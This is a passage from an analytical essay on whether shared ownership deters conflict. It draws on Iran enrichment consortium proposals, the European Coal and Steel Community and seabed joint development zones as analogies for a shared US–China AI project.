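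Domestic enrichment also has a military use even if Iran never builds a bomb. Mohammad Ghaedi, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the German broadcaster DW that Iran keeps the option of a nuclear deterrent as long as its centrifuges are running. Dividends from a shared plant on another country's island would not replace that option.

Washington might have solved part of the problem with a black box enrichment plant in Iran, run by foreigners. The nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia announced in July 2026 reportedly leaves open a similar plant on Saudi soil, run by American companies, with a decision after a two-year study. Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon official, objects in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* that the United States has refused to export enrichment even to friends such as South Korea.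 *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East* (Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou, 2026) reports that Iranian commentators complained of double standards. A black box plant in Iran would have been harder for both sides to accept, because Iran would have wanted to learn from the machines and the United States could not have relied on the Iranian police to protect foreign managers during a crisis.

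### Two attacks during negotiations

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks. It had demanded that Iran dismantle all its nuclear facilities. Ynet's *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran* notes that the American offer did not require this. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June and hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then stopped IAEA inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, testified that the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. The uranium Iran had already enriched remained a problem.

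Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* argued after the June war that a consortium with the Gulf states had become the most compelling option. When talks resumed in February 2026, an Iranian official told reporters that if Washington recognised Iran's right to enrich, Iran would consider joining a consortium, as well as sending half of its most enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Iranian officials also suggested pausing enrichment for up to three years and forming a narrower consortium to make fuel plates, according to torre.news' *Iran considering sending enriched uranium to Russia* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

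Iran also offered the United States "serious investment and tangible economic interests in Iran's oil industry", according to the *Iran Nuclear Talks Update* (2026) from JINSA, an American think tank that favours close ties with Israel. This offer applied the shared-stake argument to the state that was threatening to attack. Within days, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei.

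That is weak evidence against the argument, since the Americans did not yet own anything in Iran that a war would destroy. A promise of future contracts under a hostile government is worth little, and Washington could hope for better contracts from whoever governed Iran after the war. None of the consortium plans offered anything to Israel, which had pressed hardest for an attack. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, the proposed shareholders, were not preparing an attack. A stake can only restrain the government that holds it, so a plan meant to prevent an attack has to give a stake to the likely attacker, or to a state with the power to stop it.

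Davenport thinks Trump had probably already decided on war when the negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February. Iran's proposal included a pause in enrichment for several years, a 20 percent limit afterwards, and no accumulation of enriched gas. She thinks the proposal was too loose to prevent a weapons programme but flexible enough to negotiate over. Witkoff instead offered free fuel for Iran's research reactors, and took Iran's refusal as proof that it only wanted to enrich. Davenport thinks Iran had other reasons to refuse. It regards enrichment as a sovereign right, Trump had left the previous nuclear deal in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and Congress could have blocked the fuel deliveries.

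After the attack, Trump said that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had said two days earlier that his inspectors saw no organised weapons programme. Either Trump believed something that his own intelligence agencies did not, or the nuclear danger was not his main reason. A jointly owned plant with foreign staff might have helped in the first case by giving him better information, but it could not have helped in the second.

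### Whether foreigners on site protect a plant

Bushehr is Iran's only commercial-scale nuclear power station. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, finished building it, and Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. During the June 2025 war, President Putin said that more than 200 Russians were working at the site and that Israel had agreed to ensure their safety. An Israeli military spokesman announced a strike on Bushehr, but another Israeli official soon called the announcement a mistake. That war damaged Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, which had no foreign partners, but not the Bushehr reactor.

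The Russians at Bushehr probably made Israel more careful, but Israel had other reasons to spare the reactor. Hitting a working reactor could have spread radioactive material around the Gulf, where several countries drink desalinated seawater. The reactor was also of little use for making bombs as long as Russia took back the used fuel. Nobody has tested whether a foreign presence would protect a site where it would matter, at an enrichment plant that an attacker badly wants to destroy.

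Earlier attacks suggest that foreign involvement gives a nuclear site only limited protection. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactors several times in the 1980s, and a raid in November 1987 killed a West German engineer. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq, on a Sunday because it expected the foreign workers to be away, but the raid still killed a French technician. The French presence seems to have influenced the day of the attack but did not prevent it. In May 2026 a drone started a fire when it hit a generator near the Emirates' Barakah nuclear power station, which a South Korean company partly owns, according to Daily Sabah's *US, Saudi Arabia strike civilian nuclear deal*.

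An attacker has much more to fear from killing Russian staff than West German staff. In the earlier model, staff from a nuclear power raise c, the cost of attacking, and can do so even if their government owns no shares. But the protection ends when the staff leave, and governments usually tell their citizens to leave when war looks likely. An attacker could even ask the staff to go. The host might stop them from leaving, which would make them hostages in the ordinary sense.

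Foreign staff also offer little protection against sabotage that hurts nobody. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Russian engineers working there would not have deterred the attack, though they might have noticed the worm sooner. Engineers from a rival country might similarly deter a missile attack on an AI data centre but not the corruption of its software.

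### Bargaining under threat of another strike

The fighting stopped in April 2026. In June, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. The United States could reverse its concession more easily, because a president can restore a waived sanction with a signature, whereas Iran would need working centrifuges, which it had largely lost, to enrich its diluted uranium again. The agreement collapsed in July over the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped.

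In September Iran offered both to dilute its highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party (Harisi, 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). By early November Iranian officials were again refusing to send the material abroad, and some were discussing withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to a New York Times report cited in Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations*. Meanwhile, American and Israeli planners were choosing targets for another offensive.

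A few days later the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium on its own territory to 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 nuclear deal. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) lists the other terms as dilution of the stockpile, the return of inspectors, an end to the American naval blockade and the release of $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen Iranian money. An earlier draft named China as a possible guarantor, according to Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*. None of the reported terms includes a consortium. Iran and the mediators have kept parts of their proposals secret, so a consortium may still be under discussion in private, but publicly the two sides have gone back to bargaining over a national programme and its limits.

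Threats have probably won concessions from Iran. On 20 February 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran had not offered to suspend enrichment, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026). Six days later, Iran's written proposal included a pause of several years. But threats also make a government value whatever might deter the next attack, which for Iran is the uranium and centrifuges it is being pressed to give up. Iran has been attacked twice during talks, so its leaders have reason to suspect that a third round might also end in bombing, whatever they concede.

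This would hurt shared ownership more than a simple cap on enrichment, because partners in a plant have to build it, staff it and trust one another for decades, while a cap can begin with a few inspectors and a sealed door. In late November, Trump told reporters which mountain site he would strike if he decided to act. On 1 December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that mediators were still trying to restart the negotiations and that the American blockade remained in place.

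## Coal and steel: the pooling that was meant to make Franco-German war impossible

The European Coal and Steel Community was created, unlike the enrichment consortium that negotiators discussed with Iran. Its founders said openly that they wanted it to prevent another war between France and Germany, which had fought three since 1870. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. In the speech, published by the European Union as *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he predicted that war between the two countries would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

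Schuman did not spell out why, but his reasoning can be inferred. In 1950 a country preparing for a long war needed steel for tanks, ships and shells, and coal to make the steel and run the railways. The country would have to expand its mills years in advance and take steel away from civilian customers. An outside authority that saw every firm's investment plans and output would notice, and the neighbours would have time to react.

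The two industries would also come to depend on each other. French planners expected the heavy steel industry of Lorraine, in eastern France, to become dominant once both countries competed on equal terms. France might have to close as much as a fifth of its coal capacity, according to *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (Acheson, 1950), which the American secretary of state sent to Washington three days after the speech. French steelmakers would then rely even more on German coal.

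### A control that France was about to lose

In 1950 the United States, Britain and France still supervised West Germany. An International Authority for the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, decided how much of its coal the Germans had to export, and the Allies limited German steel output to about 11 million tonnes a year. France relied on these controls because its steelmakers needed Ruhr coal and could not match German prices.

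Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning and whose staff drafted the proposal, did not expect the controls to last. Six days before Schuman spoke, Monnet (1950) warned in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet* that Germany was already asking to make 14 million tonnes of steel. He predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give in. He expected cheap German steel to flood export markets, French industry to retreat behind tariffs, and the pre-war cartels to return. He also thought Germany might turn to the East for trade and later for political agreements.

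France was in the position of the declining state in Fearon's model. It had tried force in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. They left two years later, having gained little. In 1950 the United States wanted Germany to recover and would not have tolerated another occupation. Under Monnet's plan, France would trade control it would soon lose for shared control that Germany might accept for fifty years, the term of the eventual treaty. France also had to put its own mines and mills under the same authority.

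The exchange came just in time, because the Korean War soon weakened the limit on German steel. The war broke out seven weeks after Schuman's speech, and the Allies exempted steel for Western defence from the limit. By early 1951 German mills were producing at an annual rate of 12 to 13.3 million tonnes, above the nominal ceiling of 11.1 million. The British Cabinet's *Schuman Plan* (1951), a secret memorandum by the foreign secretary, reports that France intended to propose ending both the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits once the new treaty was in force. France planned to tell the German government this at the signing, which would help Chancellor Konrad Adenauer win over German opinion.

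Adenauer needed political help because the opposition Social Democrats had called him the "Chancellor of the Allies" for accepting the Ruhr Authority as a condition of recovery. Schuman's plan would hold France to the same rules as Germany and treat the defeated country as an equal. Adenauer announced his support in what Acheson, in a telegram, called an "embarrassingly short time". In the *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950), Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complains about the form and timing of the plan's announcement, which had embarrassed him in the House of Commons.

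The Allies kept some of their powers over German industry. In May 1951 French officials told their British and American counterparts that controls on steelmaking capacity should go, but that Allied checks on what Germans made from the finished steel would remain (Foreign Office, 1951). The Allies would also finish breaking up the big Ruhr companies themselves. The occupying powers therefore kept the check on steel use, which bore most directly on rearmament. The Community could influence how customers used steel only when it rationed supplies in a shortage.

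### Who controlled the mines and mills

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951, and the High Authority began work in August 1952 with Monnet as its first president. The Authority had nine members, no more than two from any country, who decided by majority and promised to take no instructions from governments. A levy on coal and steel production paid for it, so no government could cut off its funding.

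The Community pooled control of coal and steel, but Article 83 of its treaty left ownership of the firms unchanged (CVCE, *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*, 1951). Of the four parts of a stake, members received votes and equal access to one another's coal and steel, but no dividends. Each country kept physical custody of the mines and mills on its territory.

| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Whose agreement it needed |
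|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand figures, send inspectors with the powers of tax officials, and fine firms up to 1% of annual turnover | Nobody's |
| Investment | Require firms to submit their plans, and bar outside finance for a plan that depended on subsidies | Nobody's |
| Prices | Require public price lists and set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Nobody's, though it had to consult governments |
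| Mergers | Refuse permission, or order companies to separate | Nobody's |
| Shortages | Divide supplies among the members, wherever the coal or steel came from | Nobody's, if governments failed to agree unanimously on their own plan |
| Slumps | Set production quotas and fine firms that exceeded them | The Council of Ministers' |

The rule on shortages mattered a great deal to France because it legally barred a German government from keeping Ruhr coal for German mills when coal was scarce. The High Authority's power over investment was weaker than it looks, because a firm it had turned down could still build a mill with its own money. The British government nevertheless expected France to use every means the new system offered to slow the growth of German capacity.

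When the High Authority needed the Council's agreement, each of the six governments had one vote. A proposal passed with four votes if at least one came from France or West Germany, the only countries that each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the vote was tied, the proposal could pass on a second reading if both countries supported it.

| Votes for a proposal | Result |
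|---|---|
| West Germany and three smaller members, with France against | Passes |
| France and three smaller members, with West Germany against | Passes |
| France, West Germany and one smaller member | Passes on second reading |
| All four smaller members, with France and West Germany against | Fails |

France and West Germany could therefore block a proposal together, but neither could do so alone if the other found three allies. Every member had a veto over a few important decisions. West Germany accepted the same voting weight as France although it produced much more coal and steel. MacAskill's plan, by contrast, would give its strongest member a majority.

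If a government broke the rules, the High Authority could set it a deadline to comply, and the government could appeal to the Community's court. After that, with the approval of two-thirds of the Council, the High Authority could withhold payments or let other members take countermeasures. If those failed, it could only refer the matter to the Council. The High Authority had no police, and the treaty contained no procedure for expulsion.

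"Materially impossible" was therefore an exaggeration. A German government set on war could have taken over the Ruhr mills quickly, since its own police guarded them. But the Community could give the other members warning, and because every member was both a host and a partner, a government that seized control of its own industry would lose its guaranteed access to everyone else's. The atomic planners of 1946 had wanted a similar balance, but they would have had to build plants in other countries to get it, whereas France and Germany already had their own coal and steel industries.

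### The coal crisis

Monnet's colleagues designed the Community for a Europe short of coal. In 1958 Europe suddenly had too much, because demand had fallen while American coal and imported oil had become cheaper. Unsold coal piled up at the pits, and miners lost shifts and then jobs.

The treaty provided for this situation. In 1959 the High Authority asked the Council to recognise a "manifest crisis", which would have let the Authority set production quotas and recommend limits on imports. France and West Germany both voted against, which was enough to block the request. France already controlled its coal imports through a state agency, and West Germany had put its own duty on coal from outside the Community. Belgium, with the most expensive mines, was hit hardest, and the High Authority eventually partly closed off the Belgian market from the common market.

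The High Authority had already struggled to use its ordinary powers. Steel firms often ignored their published price lists. In 1954 the Authority responded by allowing small departures from them, but the French and Italian governments sued and the court annulled the concession. Several of the Ruhr companies that the Allies had broken up merged again, with the Authority's permission.

These events show how much the Authority's formal independence depended on the two largest members, though they did not test whether pooling could prevent war. In 1980, when the governments wanted a common response to a collapse in steel prices, the European Commission, which had by then taken over the High Authority's duties, used the same treaty article to put quotas on about 80 percent of steel production. A joint AI authority with strong formal powers might likewise be unable to use them when Washington and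 Beijing disagreed, which is when it would need them most.

### Whether the Community kept the peace

France and Germany have not fought since 1945, and the Community is often given as a reason. Economic historians have done much to undermine the simple version of this story. In *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955*, John Gillingham titled a chapter on the Community "The success of a failure". The High Authority failed to run the two industries as Monnet had intended, but the pool still ended a long struggle over who would dominate them. Another chapter title describes the pool as a "treaty settlement", a substitute for the peace treaty that the victors never signed with Germany. Gillingham also stresses how much American officials did to get the pool accepted.

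Alan Milward was more sceptical of the idealism. According to Perry Anderson's summary in the London Review of Books, Milward attributed Western Europe's long boom mainly to rising earnings and pent-up demand, and the Schuman Plan to states' "pursuit of narrow self-interest". France wanted Ruhr coal for its modernisation programme, West Germany wanted its sovereignty back, and the pool gave both governments an achievement to present to their voters. On this view, peace was at most a by-product, and governments stuck with the Community when it suited them.

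Critics often object that Milward explains too much by economics and too little by security. Monnet's paper partly supports both sides. Its most concrete passages are about the price and tonnage of steel, but it opens with a fear of war, chiefly between the American and Soviet camps, which he thought arming Germany might provoke. He wrote as if France's immediate danger was being outproduced and sidelined, and he did not describe a German invasion.

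A German invasion was hardly possible in the early 1950s anyway. West Germany had no army until 1955, and foreign troops were stationed all over the country, including about a quarter of a million American soldiers in the mid-1950s. It rearmed inside NATO, which had existed since 1949 and took command of its combat forces. The Soviet army in East Germany gave France and West Germany a common enemy. Defeat had also discredited German militarism, and the new state was a democracy whose leaders wanted to belong to the West.

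Any one of these might have prevented a war for years, and they all operated at the same time as the Community, so the absence of war is weak evidence of which ones mattered. Britain, Norway and Denmark offer a rough comparison. Germany bombed Britain and invaded the other two in 1940. All three stayed out of the Community in the 1950s and 1960s, and their relations with West Germany were just as peaceful as France's. Like France, they belonged to NATO, but they did not have France's stake in the Ruhr.

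A French vote in 1954 tested more directly whether the pool had removed French fear of Germany. One of Monnet's senior colleagues had told American diplomats that, in his personal view, the pool was designed to do this, and that France would then have no reason to oppose German rearmament. Two years after the Community opened, the French parliament rejected a plan for a common European army that would have included German soldiers. Some deputies mainly wanted to keep the French army independent, but fear of Germany had plainly not gone away. France accepted German rearmament a few months later, after Britain had promised to keep troops on the continent and West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

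The best evidence in the Community's favour comes from the Saar, a German coal and steel region that France had detached after the war. The treaty counted the Saar's representatives in the French delegation to the Community's assembly. In 1955 the Saar's voters rejected a plan to give it a separate European status, and in 1957 France let it join West Germany. France received coal deliveries and other compensation, but the common market must also have made the loss easier to accept, because French firms could buy Saar coal and steel on equal terms whichever country governed the region. Shared access to an AI project is meant to have roughly the same effect, since states have less reason to fight over something they can both use.

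The shift in power that Monnet feared also happened. West German steel output, including the Saar, rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1950 to about 34 million in 1960, by then roughly twice France's, though steel was losing much of its military importance at the same time. France neither fought nor tried to bring back the old limits. But it had also protected itself by developing an atomic bomb, which it first tested in 1960. West Germany had promised not to make such weapons, and France did not place its own under any common authority.

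The Community probably made it easier for France to accept German recovery and for Germany to accept supervision. This was valuable because a quarrel over the Ruhr could have weakened the Western alliance even without fighting. But American protection made war between France and Germany unlikely in any case, so the Community did not keep two armed rivals apart by itself.

### What a US–China project would lack

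The bargain between Paris and Bonn relied on the United States, an outside power that both depended on. It could press France to allow German growth, press the Ruhr industrialists to accept the treaty, and protect each country if the other cheated. No government could do the same for the United States and China, and the two do not share an enemy they fear more than each other.

West Germany also gained a step back to sovereignty, because it was an occupied country and the Community gave it a vote. China could not gain this in the same way. The closest parallel today is American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If Washington came to think that these would stop working within a few years because China had learned to make its own chips, it could offer to lift them while they still had value, in exchange for inspections and limits on both sides. That would be almost exactly Monnet's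 reasoning. But he thought the Americans would soon force France to give way, and nobody can force Washington to. A government that believes it is winning also has less reason to exchange its advantage for a shared rule.

Steel changed the balance of power slowly and visibly. German output grew by about 10 percent a year in the 1950s, and mills took years to build and were easy to see. No single year's growth came close to the sudden jump in strength that leads to war in Powell's model. An AI project might make a much larger jump by running better software on the same chips, which an inspector counting chips would miss.

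France and Germany already knew how to make steel, so pooling gave away few secrets. Inspectors with the High Authority's powers would learn much more in an AI laboratory, and what they learned could strengthen their own country's project. The United States and China would each have to decide whether the reassurance from inspections was worth revealing its secrets to the other.

The Community still suggests a design that neither Bostrom nor MacAskill proposes. It built no joint steelworks, and an AI version would likewise leave American and Chinese laboratories on their own soil with their own owners. A common authority would be able to see training plans, inspect data centres and ration computing power in a crisis. Because each side would keep the means to resume racing, neither would have to trust the other as host, but the authority could not stop either from leaving.

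At least one recent AI proposal borrows the Community's rules for a more ambitious international organisation, which would keep most advanced chips in a few guarded sites. The organisation would begin with a strong executive modelled on the High Authority, which governments could check and a parliament could dismiss. A large enough minority of member states could impose a pause in AI development against the executive's wishes, and a minority of perhaps 30 percent could switch off chips remotely. The Community gave a minority no such power to halt production, and the High Authority never had custody of any mines.

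These changes address the weakness that the coal crisis exposed, because two large members could no longer block action with their votes. They also bring back the risk that frightened governments would misuse a kill switch. As a last resort, member states could fire missiles at the sites, which the organisation would build far from cities for that reason. Schuman did not need such a clause because the Allied armies were already in Germany.

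## Sharing disputed seabeds: joint development zones

Two governments that claim the same area of seabed sometimes create a joint development zone, in which they set the boundary question aside and divide the oil and gas by an agreed formula. Unlike France and West Germany, which each owned the mines and mills they put under a common authority, these governments share a resource before settling who owns it. Both can gain from a deal, because without one the oil usually stays in the ground. Oil companies rarely drill where a second government might contest their licence.

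The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea encourages provisional arrangements such as joint development zones. These do not prejudice the final boundary, according to Xue's *Why Joint Development Agreements Fail* (2019), so a government can sign one without giving up its claim. That makes signing easier, but it also lets each government keep hoping to win the whole area.

### Malaysia and Thailand: half each

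Malaysia and Thailand claimed the same part of the Gulf of Thailand because they disagreed about whether a tiny Thai islet should affect the boundary. In February 1979 they signed a memorandum covering about 7,250 square kilometres. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reports that they agreed to split costs and benefits equally for 50 years.

Malaysia and Thailand then took 11 years to set up the body that would run the zone. Thailand protested in 1980 over a new Malaysian map that drew Malaysia's seabed boundary through the zone, and the two countries also quarrelled over fishing. Their oil laws clashed, since Malaysia took a share of what companies produced while Thailand granted concessions. Thailand had already promised rights in the area to two oil companies, and neither government wanted to hand real powers to a joint authority.

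A second agreement in 1990 finally created the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority. According to the Authority's *Malaysia and Thailand celebrate 40th anniversary of shared prosperity*, its board has two co-chairmen and twelve members, half from each country. Companies pay the Authority a royalty of 10 percent of production, keep up to 50 percent to cover their costs, and split the rest equally with the Authority. If companies sell $100 of gas and their costs reach the 50 percent limit, the Authority receives $10 in royalty and $20 in profit, and each government gets $15 before any taxes on the companies.

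The partners reached a gas supply agreement in 1998, which Oil & Gas Journal's *Thai-Malay supply agreement to spur gas infrastructure development in region* (1998) called historic. Production began in 2005 and the zone has worked ever since, but it took 26 years to produce any gas.

The memorandum keeps the arrangement in force if the two countries still haven't agreed on a boundary when its 50 years end in 2029. Neither can get a better deal by waiting for it to run out, and no change in the law has favoured one of them. In its anniversary book, the Malaysia-Thailand Joint Authority recalls that the governments could "either fight over it" or collaborate. A fight was never very likely, since both had belonged to the regional association ASEAN since 1967.

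### The Timor Sea: four sets of terms

Australia and Indonesia agreed on most of their seabed boundary in 1972 but left a gap south of East Timor, which Portugal then ruled. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975. Australia was one of the few countries to recognise the annexation, and in 1989 it signed the Timor Gap Treaty with Indonesia, under which the two countries shared the income from a central zone equally. Portugal sued Australia at the International Court of Justice, which declined in 1995 to decide the case because Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction.

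East Timor voted for independence in 1999, and Indonesia lost its claim. The new state, Timor-Leste, was poor and needed income at once. It had little chance of taking Australia to court, because Australia had withdrawn from compulsory rulings on sea boundaries two months before Timor-Leste became independent in May 2002. Timor-Leste accepted 90 percent of the income from the shared zone. But only about a fifth of Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped gas field in the area, lay inside the zone, so Timor-Leste's share of that field was about 18 percent.

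| Agreement | Division of the shared zone | Timor-Leste's share of Greater Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Indonesia, 1989 | 50:50 | None (not yet a state) |
| Australia and Timor-Leste, 2002–03 | 90% to Timor-Leste | About 18% |
| Australia and Timor-Leste, 2006 | 90% to Timor-Leste | 50% |
| Australia and Timor-Leste, 2018 | Timor-Leste takes over the zone's fields | 70% or 80% |

In 2006 Timor-Leste agreed not to press its boundary claim for 50 years in return for the larger share. In 2013 it alleged that Australian agents had planted listening devices in its cabinet offices in 2004, while the two governments were negotiating, and asked arbitrators to annul the treaty. Australia would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. Australian officers raided the homes or offices of Timor-Leste's lawyer and of a former intelligence officer who had disclosed the operation. The former intelligence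 officer pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to reveal secret information, and the government dropped its case against the lawyer in 2022.

Timor-Leste then started a compulsory conciliation under the law of the sea. Australia had to take part, but the conciliators could not impose a boundary. In March 2018 the two countries signed a treaty that put much of the boundary about midway between their coasts. They still share Greater Sunrise. Timor-Leste will receive 70 percent of the government revenue if the gas is piped to its coast and 80 percent if it goes to Australia.

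Each change favoured Timor-Leste, which could never have threatened Australia with force. It probably gained because the law had moved towards its position, companies wanted legal certainty before investing in Greater Sunrise, and Australia looked bad taking oil revenue from one of the poorest countries in Asia. A partner that had fallen far behind the host of a shared AI project would need similar help from outside, but there is no established law on who owns the gains from AGI.

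If the spying allegation is true, the stronger partner gained an advantage in the talks without breaking any rule about shares. A host with much better AI than its partner might find it easy to read the partner's messages and learn the lowest offer the partner would accept.

### Japan and South Korea: waiting for 2028

In 1969 the International Court of Justice described a country's continental shelf as the natural prolongation of its land. On that basis, South Korea claimed the seabed almost as far as the Okinawa Trough, a deep trench close to Japan's southwestern islands, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *Continental Shelf Agreement Emerges as a New Variable in Korea-Japan Relations*. Japan wanted a line midway between the two coasts. In January 1974 the two countries agreed to share 82,557 square kilometres, an area about four-fifths the size of South Korea, for 50 years after the agreement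 took effect. Companies from both sides would split any output equally.

China, which also claims part of the area, protested, and Japanese opposition parties used the protest to delay ratification until 1978. Exploration began in 1980 but found nothing worth producing. The agreement requires operating companies from both countries, so either government can stop work by failing to appoint one. The Korea Times (2024) reports that Japan has not appointed any for further exploration since 1993.

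Meanwhile the law had changed. The 1982 convention gave every coastal state the seabed out to 200 nautical miles, whatever its geology, and courts began using a median line as their starting point where two states' claims overlapped. Most of the zone lies on Japan's side of such a line. *The Oil Blessing?*, a doctoral dissertation (O'Brien 2023), reports that Seoul suspects Tokyo of waiting for 2028, when the agreement can end.

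A simple calculation suggests when Japan would have begun to gain by waiting. Suppose the zone held oil worth 100, and Japan expected to get 50 by sharing it at once or 80 under a median line after 2028. If Japan valued income 3 percent less for each year of delay, the 80 would have been worth about 28 in 1993 and more than 50 only from about 2012. At 1 percent a year, waiting would already have been the better choice in 1993. The dry wells are therefore probably the better explanation for Japan's early loss of interest, and the law may explain why it has not returned.

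Since 22 June 2025, either country has been able to give notice that it will end the agreement, The Korea Times (2025) reported. The notice period is three years. Korean newspapers usually describe 2028 as the expiry date, but the agreement will continue after that unless one side ends it. The joint committee met in 2024 for the first time in 39 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *'7 Gwanggu Joint Development' at a Crossroads... Korea-Japan Meeting After 39 Years*, but the meeting achieved little.

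In March 2026 Japan's ambassador in Seoul said that the two countries should avoid a confrontation over the zone as far as possible. Segye Ilbo's editorial *주한 日대사 “7광구 대립 불원”, 한·일 지혜 모아야* welcomed his remarks but called the issue a time bomb. HeadTopics' *제7광구 공동개발협정 종료 2년 남겨…한·일 중·지정학적 갈등 재현되나* reported that, two years before the 2028 date, Japan was still considering whether to end the agreement, while South Korea wanted to extend it. Japan was hesitating because ending the zone might give China an excuse to move in. Fear of China may therefore be doing more than the oil to preserve the agreement, although HeadTopics repeats an old estimate that the area could hold oil worth 9,000 trillion won, roughly $6 trillion.

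### China and Japan: an understanding without a treaty

China claims the East China Sea shelf on the same geological grounds as South Korea does, and Japan again wants a median line. By the mid-2000s Chinese companies were developing gas fields just west of that line, and Japan worried that their wells would draw gas from the Japanese side.

In June 2008 the two governments announced an understanding that they would jointly explore one block, in an area with no proven oil or gas, and that Japanese companies could invest in the Chunxiao field, which China was already developing. A treaty was supposed to follow.

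China and Japan never carried out their 2008 deal on joint development in the East China Sea. Chinese nationalists attacked it, and O'Brien thinks Beijing realised its public would dislike the implied recognition of Japan's claim up to the median line. China began to call the plan "cooperative development", a phrase that avoids admitting a dispute. According to Xue, China also wanted joint development near the disputed Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, while Japan wanted it along the median line, including four fields on the Chinese side. Japan protested in 2010 when China resumed work at the Chunxiao gas field. That September a Chinese fishing boat collided with a Japanese coast guard ship, and in 2012 the Japanese government bought one of the islands from its private owner.

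These quarrels may have been enough to end the plan, but China also had less and less reason to want it. It could produce gas on its own side without Japanese help, and its economy overtook Japan's in 2010. Agreeing to a median line in 2008 would have tied China to a boundary that it might hope to improve on later. There is no direct evidence that Chinese leaders reasoned this way.

### Counting successes and failures

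| Zone | Who could expect to do better later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia–Thailand | Neither | Gas since 2005 |
| Timor Sea | Timor-Leste, if it could press its boundary claim | Oil and gas produced, terms rewritten, boundary agreed |
| Japan–South Korea | Japan, from the early 1980s | No drilling for decades |
| China–Japan | China | Never carried out |

The table suggests that an agreed split works best when neither side expects a stronger claim soon. The Timor Sea is a partial exception, because Timor-Leste expected a better claim and still shared. Unlike Japan, which was rich enough to leave the oil in the ground, Timor-Leste depended on petroleum for most of its government's income, so it accepted a share of the revenue while continuing to dispute the boundary.

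Xue reaches a different explanation from a larger comparison, of 19 agreements signed between 1958 and 2008. She counts seven as failures, meaning that the partners made no substantial progress within five years or that one of them later cancelled the agreement. She checks six possible causes: low oil prices, energy independence, domestic opposition, interference by other countries, disputes over details and worsening relations between the partners. Only worsening relations fit consistently. She concludes that good relations have to come first, and that governments should not expect a joint zone to create them.

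Relations worsened in only five of the seven failures. Xue set aside the other two, Vietnam–Cambodia and Colombia–Jamaica, because they contradicted the pattern. She argues that the first was mainly about confirming sovereignty over islands, but says of the second only that the two countries put off carrying it out without explanation. She doesn't count Japan–South Korea as a failure because exploration took place, even though the zone has been inactive since the early 1990s. She also doesn't count the end of the Timor Gap Treaty, because East Timor's independence was beyond the partners' control, but it would count as a failure in a study of whether a stake survives political upheaval.

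Worsening relations could also result from a government's expectation that it will win more by waiting. Such a government has less reason to avoid a quarrel, and may start one by publishing a new map or drilling alone. In four of Xue's five remaining failures, relations broke down over the same boundary or territorial dispute that the zone was supposed to manage.

O'Brien lists 27 agreements and could judge the outcome of 23. Of those, 15 (65 percent) went into operation, though at least three took more than ten years. He counts an agreement as operating if the partners set up the arrangement and either issued licences or could have done so, which is an easier test than producing oil. Zones meant mainly to build trust between the partners consistently failed. His examples are the China–Japan agreement and the 1995 agreement between Britain and Argentina on waters near the Falkland Islands.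 Britain confined joint exploration to a small area and reserved the right to explore elsewhere alone, and Argentina withdrew in 2007.

There are only two cases, but they are the most relevant ones for a shared stake between hostile AI powers, which would also be meant to reduce distrust. Neither study measures whether joint zones made fighting less likely. Governments that sign such agreements are often on good terms already, so a peaceful record would be weak evidence that the zones prevent conflict.

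### When a partner can do better alone

A fixed share of an AI project could lapse without any seizure, as the Japanese–Korean zone did. Suppose a host and its partner agree to split the income 60 to 40 because the partner could build a competing project. If the host's models later improve so fast that the partner can't catch up, the host could take nearly everything by working alone. It could stop sending people to the joint committee, or never approve the next training run, while moving its best researchers to a national project.

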